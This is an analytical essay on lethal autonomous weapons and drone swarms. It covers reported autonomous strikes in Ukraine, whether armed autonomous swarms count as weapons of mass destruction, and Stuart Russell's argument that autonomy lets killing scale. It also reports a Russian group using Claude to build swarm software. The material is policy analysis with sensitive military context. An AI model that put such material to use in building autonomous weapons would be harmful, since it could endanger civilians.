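# Whether autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and how their tactical use could escalate

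## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms: terms and present use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and some critics call them killer robots. The current debate is mostly about small flying drones that carry explosives, a camera and a computer that can recognise objects in the camera's picture. Some researchers argue that because nobody has to steer each drone, a few people could one day use them to kill on the scale of chemical or nuclear weapons. Others reply that cost, logistics, defences and better alternatives are obstacles to this. A separate worry is that fighting between armies equipped with such weapons could escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war.

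Much of this disagreement depends on what the machines do by themselves and how many people it takes to operate them. News reports often use "autonomous" and "swarm" for weapons that differ in both respects, so the terms need care.

### Which steps the machine takes

To attack a single target, a person or machine searches an area, identifies a possible target there (such as a truck, a soldier, or a fuel tank), decides to attack it, and strikes. Weapons differ in how many of these four steps a person performs.

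With a remotely piloted drone, a person performs all four. The pilot watches the video from the drone's camera, finds a target, and flies the drone into it or releases a bomb over it. If the radio link fails, the attack usually fails too.

A homing munition guides itself to a target that a person has found and chosen, following that particular object by its heat, radar echo or appearance on camera. For example, the developers of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, say that it can strike by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Until the summer of 2026, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only to home in on targets that people had chosen, according to *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news site Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation.

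A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. The term applies whether a person or software chooses the target. In some models, an operator watches the video and approves the dive. Others have onboard software that can choose the target itself, and only these are autonomous weapons.

| Weapon | Search | Identify | Decide | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
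| Remotely piloted drone | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Homing munition | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Loitering munition under an operator's control | Person, through the munition's camera | Person, sometimes with help from software | Person | Machine or person |
| Autonomous weapon | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

In the last row, people still decide to launch the weapon and set limits beforehand, such as the area or the kinds of object it may attack, but they do not choose the individual target. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy similarly defines LAWS in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) as systems that identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks.

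A missing radio link therefore does not make a weapon autonomous. A missile needs no link to fly to coordinates entered before launch, but a person still chose its target. Drones that fly without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Many of them are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

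The idea of an autonomous weapon is not new. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in the AFP article that Al-Monitor carried, points out that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. But a mine stays where a soldier put it and cannot tell a soldier from a child. A drone with image recognition can search for targets and tell some kinds of object from others, though its software can make mistakes.

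### Drones en masse and drone swarms

Autonomy describes a weapon's relation to its operator, while "swarm" describes how drones relate to one another. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) defines a drone swarm as multiple unmanned platforms or weapons that pursue a shared objective and change their behaviour based on communication with one another. If the drones do not communicate in this way and people coordinate them instead, either live or through a pre-programmed plan, Kallenborn calls them drones en masse.

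Under this definition, drones form a swarm if they share information that changes what each of them does, regardless of how many there are or how far apart they fly. Three drones several miles apart can therefore be a swarm, while five hundred launched together on separate preset routes are not. Communication lets a swarm do things that drones on preset routes cannot, such as close the gap when one is lost, or assign different drones to sense, attack, relay messages and serve as decoys.

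The distinction matters first because it affects the operators' workload. Human attention limits how many drones a team can direct, and Kallenborn expects this limit to be most restrictive for drones en masse, where people do all the coordinating. He cites a review by Amy Hocraffer and Chang S. Nam, which found that the level of autonomy is the main factor in whether a human controller helps or hinders the management of a large swarm. A preset plan also reduces the operators' workload, but the drones then cannot adapt when the target moves.

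Autonomy can also remove the need for one pilot per drone, even without a swarm. The contrast between swarms and drones en masse can hide this possibility. If each drone searches for and picks its own target, the operators have little to do after launch, even if the drones never exchange data. Without that exchange, however, two drones may attack the same truck.

A defender can break up a swarm's coordination by interfering with the messages between its drones or with the algorithms that act on those messages. Drones en masse lack this weakness, though under live control they depend on the link to their operators. They are also easier to assemble. Hobby drones can fly en masse, but getting drones to coordinate is a serious technical challenge, especially, in Kallenborn's view, for groups without state backing. According to the same study, engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute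 of Technology built some of the first drone swarms, but an armed swarm that works under fire is much harder to build than a laboratory demonstration.

Kallenborn calls the most worrying kind of drone swarm an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), meaning one that carries weapons and both moves and picks targets by itself. The term excludes swarms that carry only cameras and armed swarms that coordinate their own flight while a person approves every target. Kallenborn reasons that a massive armed swarm would probably need full autonomy because no team could direct it. Kallenborn also argues that AFADS are weapons of mass destruction, a claim that can be tested only once mass destruction is defined.

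### Tactical and strategic weapons

Tactical weapons are used in a particular battle, such as a mortar that clears a trench. Strategic weapons, such as long-range nuclear missiles, threaten a state's cities, economy or nuclear forces. Size and price are poor guides to the difference, because it depends on how a weapon is used as well as on the hardware. A cheap drone used tactically against supply trucks at the front becomes a strategic weapon when it is flown into a parked nuclear bomber.

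The autonomous weapons that armies have used so far are tactical by this standard. They are small, and investigators or manufacturers have attributed fewer than ten deaths to any one attack. Any claim that they could become strategic weapons, or weapons of mass destruction, is therefore an extrapolation from a short and unclear record.

### The test near Bakhmut

The recorded use of autonomous weapons arguably begins in Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made drones used in the civil war there "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out that the panel's report left it unclear whether those drones had killed anyone. Later claims of a "first" therefore tend to concern deaths rather than attacks.

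The best-known such claim appeared in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* on 10 June 2026. It concerns a test that Ukrainian forces reportedly carried out around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

In Kokhanovskyy's account, relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line in what the maker calls "Terminator mode". The drones had no connection to their operators, returned no video, and were to attack whatever they found in the area. People then flew piloted drones over the area to check the results, and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later accounts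 report this as two dead, or at least two.

If the account is true, this was an autonomous weapon in the full sense, because the machine performed all four steps. But the evidence is thin. It rests on one man's word, and a drone maker has a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced products. Nobody watched the attack live, so the deaths are inferred from what was seen later through the piloted drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported the story with the caution "if true".

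Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to the August article in Small Wars Journal. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because Ukraine officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, and confirming the test would look like admitting that someone broke the rule or obtained an exception. According to Tom's Hardware, other officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. The test also seems to have been a one-off. One academic took this as a hint that keeping people in control had proved more effective militarily. That is possible, but legal caution would explain the lack of further tests equally well.

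### The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large Ukrainian city near the front, and killed three people. On 24 August, the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone responsible. Its sources were Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone, a Molniya, and of others of the same model.

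Meduza lists the experts' evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small commercial computers in the wreckage, made by the American chip company Nvidia. The data were not encrypted, so the experts could view stored images of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

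From this they reconstructed the attack. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and near the end of the flight the software was to pick out an object there, apparently a propane tank. According to the investigative outlet The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building close to the station and exploded nearby before reaching that stage.

These three people died because a drone on its way to a fuel tank hit something else, so it would be wrong to say that a computer chose to kill them. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

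The Molniya counts as autonomous under the definition used here, because its software was looking for a kind of object rather than a particular object that a person had picked out, and nobody could see what it had found or call it off. A sceptic could object that people chose the petrol station and the software chose only where on the site to strike, much as some guided missiles match a stored picture to find their aim point. The objection has some force, since the software had much less choice than in the account from Bakhmut, where anything in the area could be a target.

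Some of the facts are also uncertain. The investigators all come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other wrecked drones with the Nvidia module inside, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. The code can show what the software was able to recognise, but not, by itself, what it did in the last seconds of this flight. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own but denied selling them in Russia. Nvidia's confirmation supports the account of the hardware, but it is not evidence of who or what picked the target.

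Other reports make the general picture more credible. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described AI-guided Molniya drones over the city three days before the strike. *Russia Is Making Mass Use of Autonomous Molniya Drones with AI in Zaporizhzhia* (Kostenko, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report published the same day, credits the observation to Serhiy Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", who examines captured drones for Ukraine. Beskrestnov also showed the BBC an intercepted Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). These reports predate the New York Times investigation or are independent of it, but they rely heavily on Beskrestnov. The Guardian's war briefing of 12 September, however, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites for the three deaths, came almost three weeks after the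 New York Times published its findings.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) similarly limits the "first" to deaths that Russia inflicted, so it does not conflict with the earlier Ukrainian test. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

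### Which swarms are swarms

Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Small Wars Journal both call the ten drones near Bakhmut a swarm, but neither offers evidence that the drones communicated with one another. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no connection to their operators, which does not establish whether they were connected to each other. Unless more evidence emerges, it is safer to describe them as ten autonomous weapons used en masse. The same applies to the half-dozen drones over Zaporizhzhia, where the evidence is more direct because they transmitted no radio signals and so could hardly have coordinated by radio.

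Other cases fit the definition better. According to Kallenborn, the US Department of Defense flew an unarmed swarm of 103 microdrones that made decisions collectively, in a test he dates to January 2017. In *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn credits Israel with the first combat use of a drone swarm by any state, in May 2021. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine had been attacking Russian positions for much of the previous year with groups of drones that coordinate with each other. The newspaper's sources, as quoted in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288*, were a senior Ukrainian officer and the company that makes the software. Such coordination makes a group of drones a swarm, but it isn't enough to make an AFADS, because humans may still pick the targets.

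No attack reported by late 2026 clearly involved armed drones that communicated with each other and chose their own targets, but at least one group has been trying to build such a system. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuses of its model Claude that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), one case involved a Russian group using Claude to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of explosive drones. Anthropic can cut a group off from Claude, but that does not stop the group from using another model.

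## What makes a weapon one of mass destruction

The term "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) has no agreed definition. Some governments and scholars define it by type, using a list that always includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Others define it by effect, as any weapon that can kill very large numbers of people or cause massive destruction. A drone that carries ordinary explosives is not on the usual list, but a large enough group of such drones might qualify by effect. Treaties, prison sentences and arguments for going to war all depend on which definition is used.

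### Definitions by type and by effect

In 2006, Seth Carus found more than 40 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in what *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) describes as the fullest survey of the subject. The US government alone used 20 different definitions, according to a 2012 edition of the survey that Kallenborn cites. Kallenborn lists six groups of official US definitions, which treat explosive drones very differently.

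| WMD are... | Basis | Would explosive drones count? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Type | No |
| Those three plus radiological weapons (CBRN) | Type | No |
| CBRN weapons plus high explosives | Type | Yes, even one |
| CBRN weapons that kill large numbers or destroy massively | Type and effect | No |
| Any weapon that kills large numbers or destroys massively | Effect | Yes, if the attack is large enough |
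| Weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which may include explosives and cyberattacks | Effect | Probably |

The United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others named. Carus considers this definition authoritative, and drones might qualify under its clause about future weapons.

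The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted the formula in 1948, as Enemark notes, to separate these weapons from conventional ones and so limit its own mandate. Kallenborn's study and a magazine article he published the same year (Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*) both wrongly date it to 1946. An older phrase, "weapons adaptable to mass destruction", comes from a statement by the American, British and Canadian leaders in November 1945. The UN General Assembly repeated that phrase without defining it in its first resolution, in January 1946, which may explain the mistake. The Assembly restated the 1948 formula in 1977.

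The mistake does not weaken Kallenborn's argument, but the formula's origin helps explain its vagueness. The Commission needed only a rough line between two sets of negotiations. "Comparable" could mean comparable to an atomic bomb or to a chemical shell, which differ enormously in destructive power.

American criminal law defines the term much more broadly. Section 2332a in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers weapons that use toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation, but also any "destructive device". The Ninth Circuit's guide to instructing juries, *Firearms—Unlawful Transportation of Destructive Device*, includes explosive bombs, grenades, mines and small missiles in that category. The statute sets no minimum number of deaths. It applies to people who act "without lawful authority", and the sentence can be life in prison, or death if the attack kills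 someone.

American prosecutors have applied the term "weapon of mass destruction" to quite small plots. Enemark mentions charges over a shoe bomb, pipe bombs and an attempted car bombing in Times Square. In 2025 Skyler Philippi, a 24-year-old from Tennessee, pleaded guilty to attempting to use a WMD after he equipped a drone to attack an electrical substation in Nashville, according to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty*. So in an American court a single drone carrying a bomb can be a WMD, whether or not it is autonomous. The legal definition is therefore little help in deciding whether drone swarms belong in the same category as nuclear weapons.

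### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn begins with the weaknesses of these definitions. A list gives no reason for adding or leaving out a new weapon. A definition by effect takes in large conventional bombs, and even things that are not weapons, such as a chemical plant that terrorists might blow up. He therefore asks why governments treat WMD separately in the first place, with their own agencies, policies and treaties. He finds three reasons, and turns each into a test:

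- **Degree of harm.** WMD can cause far more casualties than other weapons.
- **Inability to spare civilians.** Wind can carry gas or germs into a town, and a nuclear blast is too large to confine to soldiers.
- **Method of action.** WMD harm people through disease, poison or radiation, where conventional weapons rely on impact and blast.

Kallenborn concludes that drone swarms as a class are not WMD, since people can still choose the targets. He makes an exception for armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS), which move and choose targets on their own. He counts these as WMD because he thinks they pass the tests on harm and on civilians, even though they fail the one on method.

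### Degree of harm

Kallenborn argues that a swarm can grow until it passes any threshold of harm, and that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass nearly all of them. The main limit, he says, is the need for software that can manage the messages between so many drones. He suggests a rough baseline of 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as one hand grenade, and says that modelling should replace this figure with a less arbitrary one.

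But every weapon passes this test in large enough numbers. Ten thousand rifles can also kill any number of people. A nuclear bomb is different because it takes only one. The test is meaningful only if a swarm counts as a single weapon in some way that a division's rifles do not.

One possible reason is that the drones in a swarm communicate and act together. This reason is rather weak, because the guns of an artillery battery also act together under one command. A better reason is that autonomous drones need fewer people to use them. Ten thousand rifles need ten thousand people to fire them, while a few operators might launch a very large number of autonomous drones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell relies on this point when he claims that autonomous weapons become WMD because they scale. However, autonomy saves this labour even without a swarm. Kallenborn accepts something close to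 this when he writes that any lethal autonomous weapon capable of causing mass casualties could qualify.

The evidence for scaling was thin in 2020. Kallenborn found no case of a true swarm attacking anyone. His closest example was an attack by 13 homemade drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia reported no injuries, and he found no independent confirmation of a rebel group's claim to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he also points out that the chip company Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later, and suggests that 2,018 drones with bombs could cause mass casualties. That may be true, but these flights are weak evidence about swarms. In his own study, he notes that the roughly one thousand drones in the 2018 Winter Olympics show followed a preset programme and did not communicate with each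 other.

Kallenborn is also inconsistent about size. He rejects the UN formula partly because chemical and biological weapons can be tiny. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, so a weapon of "comparable" effect could be a handgun. But he sets small drone swarms aside because almost all traditional WMD can be trivially small too. If he judges drones by their largest swarms, he should also judge poisons by their largest versions, and the UN formula would then be less empty than he suggests.

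Whether a drone swarm counts as a WMD depends on where the threshold is set. Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argues that a swarm becomes a WMD once it is large enough to match the destructive power of CBRN weapons, whatever munitions it carries. The article cites Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who objected to nuclear weapons in 1996 because a single use could "kill millions". A thousand grenades could not kill anywhere near that many people. Kallenborn more modestly compares swarms to chemical weapons, some biological weapons and potentially smaller nuclear weapons.

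### Inability to spare civilians

The argument that autonomous weapons endanger civilians rests on the limits of what software can see and understand. An autonomous weapon has to tell a rifle from a rake, possibly through smoke, rain or branches. Even correctly identifying a rifle may not be enough, since a farmer may own one, guerrillas often wear no uniform, and the laws of war protect a soldier too badly wounded to fight. In a swarm, a drone that mistakes a refugee convoy for a military one can pass the error to the others, which may then attack as well.

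Kallenborn describes a contrary view from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots may one day be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Arkin gives six reasons. Robots are expendable, so they can wait longer before firing. Their sensors may be better than human senses. They have no emotions to cloud their judgement, and they are less prone to seeing what they expect to see. They can combine more information faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report crimes the soldiers commit.

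Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion and bias helps only if the machine's judgement is close to a human's. Armies will not want to lose costly robots, so they may not make them much more patient than soldiers. The ability to report crimes is irrelevant when a robot fights alone. These points are fair, but they do not show that autonomous weapons can never tell civilians from combatants, and Kallenborn agrees that future technology may ease the problem.

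His wording varies on this issue. The Modern War Institute article calls AFADS "inherently" unable to tell civilians from soldiers, while the longer study mostly limits the claim to the near term. The difference matters because engineers might be able to reduce an autonomous drone's mistakes, but they cannot make nerve gas tell people apart.

In 2020, Kallenborn thought that reliable discrimination might require near-human AI, and that such AI was unlikely in the near future, "if ever". AI models can now describe in detail what is happening in a photograph or video, including what people are wearing and carrying, so it is harder to argue that no machine could discriminate reliably. But the best models need far more computing power than a small drone carries, and the autonomous drones reported from Ukraine appear to do something simpler. The code that investigators found in Russia's Molniya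 drones, for example, was for recognising kinds of object.

An object can be correctly identified and still be unlawful to attack. In Zaporizhzhia, the software could have identified the propane tank perfectly and the drone could still have hit a civilian site, because people had sent it to a petrol station. Near Bakhmut, the reported order to attack anything in the area left little room for discrimination between targets. Arkin's claim depends on comparing the software's error rate with that of soldiers under the same conditions, but the accounts of these attacks give neither figure.

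Where a weapon is used also matters. Kallenborn gives the example of the SGR-A1, a South Korean gun turret that can pick targets by itself. It stands in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, where there are very few civilians, and it cannot leave. A weapon that moves by itself might follow a target into a village or wander there by mistake. Telling military targets from civilian ones is easier at sea, because warships look different from merchant ships and there are no trees to hide them. Kallenborn concludes that the choice of place and target reduces the difficulty but does not remove it.

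The same reasoning creates a problem for the test, because an inability to spare civilians is neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapon to be called a WMD. A nuclear weapon used against warships in mid-ocean might kill no civilians, but people would still call it a WMD. Few people outside the US legal system would call a landmine a WMD, even though it cannot spare civilians.

### Method of action

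AFADS fail this test because they kill with bullets and explosives. A drone could carry a chemical agent, but then the agent is the WMD and the drone only delivers it.

Kallenborn does not explain why passing two of the three tests should be enough. Radiological weapons offer some support for the rule, since many definitions of WMD include them even though, by his own account, they do not easily cause mass casualties. But an unusual method of harm is the one feature that all the CBRN types share and that conventional weapons lack. Much of what governments do about WMD follows from this feature, including providing vaccines, protective suits and radiation detectors, none of which would help against a drone. Kallenborn concedes that it would make no sense to make an organisation that works on protective gear responsible for AFADS, but he thinks one that tries to prevent mass-casualty terrorism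 should take them on.

### Hard cases

Each definition gives awkward answers when applied to past killings.

| Case | Deaths | WMD by type? | WMD by effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombing of Tokyo, March 1945 | About 100,000 in one night | No | Yes |
| Machetes and small arms, Rwanda, 1994 | More than 500,000 in about 100 days | No | Only if all the weapons count together |
| Landmines | Usually one or a few per mine | No | Only if all the mines count together |
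| Airliners, 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | No | Yes |
| Sarin on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | Yes | No |

The firebombing of Tokyo is the most difficult case for Kallenborn. It killed more people in one night than the 68,000 Enemark says the atomic bomb killed at Hiroshima, and it burned homes and factories alike, so it passes and fails the same tests as AFADS. Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote of the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo that conventional bombing "need not be as indiscriminate as this". That is true, but it is also true of an AFADS sent against warships on the open sea. If bombers don't count as weapons of mass destruction because of how people can use them, some swarms shouldn't count either.

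In the Rwandan genocide, the killers mostly chose their victims at close range, with weapons about as discriminating as weapons can be. The death toll was enormous because so many people took part, so calling the machete a WMD would miss what made the genocide possible. The labour argument deserves attention because, if machines could replace most of those participants, mass killing would no longer require so many willing people.

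Kallenborn uses the September 11 airliners to illustrate what is wrong with defining WMD by effect, since an airliner is not a weapon until someone uses it as one. American prosecutors nevertheless charged Zacarias Moussaoui with conspiring to use "airplanes... as missiles", which Enemark lists among the WMD cases.

The sarin attack has the opposite problem, which Enemark argues is typical of chemical weapons. On the Western Front in the First World War, only two to three per cent of gassed soldiers died, and gas accounted for less than one per cent of battle deaths. Kallenborn counts more than 1.3 million chemical casualties in that war and about 90,000 deaths, or roughly seven per cent. On either figure, gas injured far more people than it killed. Whether chemical weapons pass the test on harm therefore depends partly on whether one counts casualties or deaths. If they fail, showing that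 drones can do as much harm as chemical weapons would not show that drones pass.

### What the label would change

Two treaties would apply directly if states accepted that AFADS are WMD. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction" in orbit or on the moon, and the Seabed Treaty forbids placing them on the ocean floor. Neither treaty defines the term. Kallenborn also lists the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, but it expired in 2009.

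The two treaties would restrict only swarms that wait on the seabed or in orbit, and would have no effect on a truckload of drones outside a city. Kallenborn also sees a risk that states that want drones on the seabed might abandon the seabed treaty altogether, and it would then no longer keep nuclear weapons off the seabed either.

Other rules would need new negotiations. Kallenborn notes that UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep WMD from terrorists, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the Council might have to extend it to drones. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, does not make the use of WMD a crime as such. Viveros Álvarez nevertheless argues that deploying a swarm that counts as a WMD would be an international crime, since WMD by definition cause widespread harm. That goes too far, because crimes against humanity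 require an attack directed against civilians, and a large swarm might attack only an army. Viveros Álvarez concedes that the label might bring no immediate restriction, and puts more hope in stigma, which might lead states to hold back to avoid condemnation and then to agree to a ban.

Kallenborn also draws on history to argue that the WMD approach works unusually well. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while in 2020, 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, had still not joined the landmine treaty. But armies may also have given up chemical and biological weapons more easily because these are unreliable and well-equipped troops can protect themselves against them, whereas mines remain useful. If autonomous drones prove as useful as mines, armies may not give them up just because they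 are labelled WMD.

In politics the label has mostly served to justify force. President George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested heavily on WMD that Iraq supposedly had. Critics say the term let the public confuse chemical and biological weapons with nuclear ones. Kallenborn answers with a 2012 Washington Post poll on the Syrian civil war. Only 17 per cent of Americans wanted military involvement, but 63 per cent would support it if Syria used chemical weapons on its people, and 70 per cent if it lost control of them. The pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, so the word "WMD" cannot have caused the change. This is a good reply to the critics, but it also weakens the case for extending the label to drones, because if people react to poison gas itself, they may not react the same way to drones that a government has reclassified.

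The term has most recently been stretched to cover a drug. In the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), President Donald Trump declared illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its main ingredients to be WMD. The order cites hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths, but that total adds up the effects of a very large number of separate sales over many years, and almost anything lethal could qualify if counted that way. The order also tells officials to consider whether the military should provide resources for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that the order could open the way to abusive military action. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* raised the concern that a trend of labelling drugs as WMD could dilute controls on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological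 weapons.

### Whether to keep the term

Enemark would drop the term "weapons of mass destruction". He writes that nuclear weapons are arguably the only ones certain to cause mass destruction. Biological weapons might do so but probably would not, and chemical weapons are closer to conventional ones. Putting all three under one name exaggerates the danger of chemical weapons and draws attention away from nuclear weapons. It also hides differences in defence, since a government can issue gas masks or treat the sick but can do nothing comparable against a nuclear blast. He adds that until around 1991, people almost always used the term for nuclear weapons alone.

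Kallenborn agrees that the term is vague but thinks the alternatives are worse. "CBRN" also groups very different weapons, from acid to city-destroying bombs, and it offers no rule for deciding when something new belongs. He argues that only a term that refers to mass destruction lets analysts ask whether an emerging weapon deserves the same treatment.

Enemark's argument is stronger for comparing known threats, because "nuclear" or "chemical" is always more exact. Kallenborn's point about new weapons is sound, but analysts don't need the label to ask how many people an attack with autonomous drones could kill and how few people it would take to launch one.

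## The argument that autonomy lets killing scale

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case that a few people could use autonomous weapons to kill very many. He calls such weapons "scalable", a term from computing, and explains it in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a podcast. A service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware lets it do a thousand times as much work. Google answers billions of queries a day by adding computers, not by hiring billions of people, and Russell thinks autonomy would let killing grow in the same way. His argument has five premises:

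1. With conventional weapons, more killing takes more people, because someone has to aim each rifle or fly each drone.
2. An autonomous weapon needs no such person, so the number of weapons an attacker can use no longer depends on the number of operators.
3. Factories can produce these weapons cheaply and in very large numbers.
4. Defences will not stop a large enough attack.
5. Someone will want to carry one out.

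If all five premises hold, a small group could kill a very large number of people. The second premise is the new one. Rifles already satisfy the third, since they are cheap and, by Russell's figure, private owners hold 75 million Kalashnikovs.

### From the first interviews to *Slaughterbots*

Russell outlined the argument in a 2015 interview for Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* He predicted that autonomous weapons would come in clouds of thousands or more, each with just enough force to kill one person. He guessed that an arms race could eventually bring the price down to $10 apiece. He expected people to invent countermeasures, but thought the mature weapons would be as unstoppable as nuclear ones.

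Earlier that year, Russell had addressed diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva. He recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022) that he tried to appeal to governments' self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments would move them. He imagined lethal quadcopters smaller than a tin of shoe polish. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and all could attack at once because nobody would have to supervise them. Campaigners for a ban thought at the time that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most.

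Many officials still had a different danger in mind. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a senior American defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell decided to make a film to explain the real worry more clearly. *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute drama funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against such weapons, premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017 and soon had millions of views.

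In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills. He boasts that $25 million worth of drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of the US Congress and students in several countries. All the drones on screen are computer-generated, though Russell says many of his colleagues in AI took the sales pitch for a real one. The Russian ambassador in Geneva called it science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

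In the interview with Crowder, Russell summed up the argument by saying that once machines can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". But he also said that someone with only a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, because human pilots are still more effective. Autonomy becomes necessary only when the attacker wants tens of thousands, a limit on the argument that his critics have rarely used. His argument is therefore about attacks far larger than any that autonomous weapons have carried out so far, and small attacks are weak evidence for or against it.

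By March 2019 Russell was putting more emphasis on production. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he said that people could already build a working prototype and that the barrier was mass production. This explains why he thinks a treaty would help even though nobody could stop every amateur, since inspectors would have a better chance of finding a factory than a garage workshop. It also explains why he worries little about autonomous tanks, which cost millions of dollars each. He has discussed a ban on small anti-personnel weapons alone, which would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, though he much prefers a full ban.

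Kallenborn's AFADS endanger civilians because the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Russell instead fears software that can tell people apart very well, because its owner could order it to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Better recognition would therefore make Kallenborn's swarm less dangerous to civilians but make Russell's weapon more dangerous to them. Russell now thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental deaths.

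### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, answered the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but was "very much science fiction".

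He did not dispute the engineering. His quarrel was with four other things that the film takes for granted, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an article in favour of developing military AI, quotes from him:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defences against them exist.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
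- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

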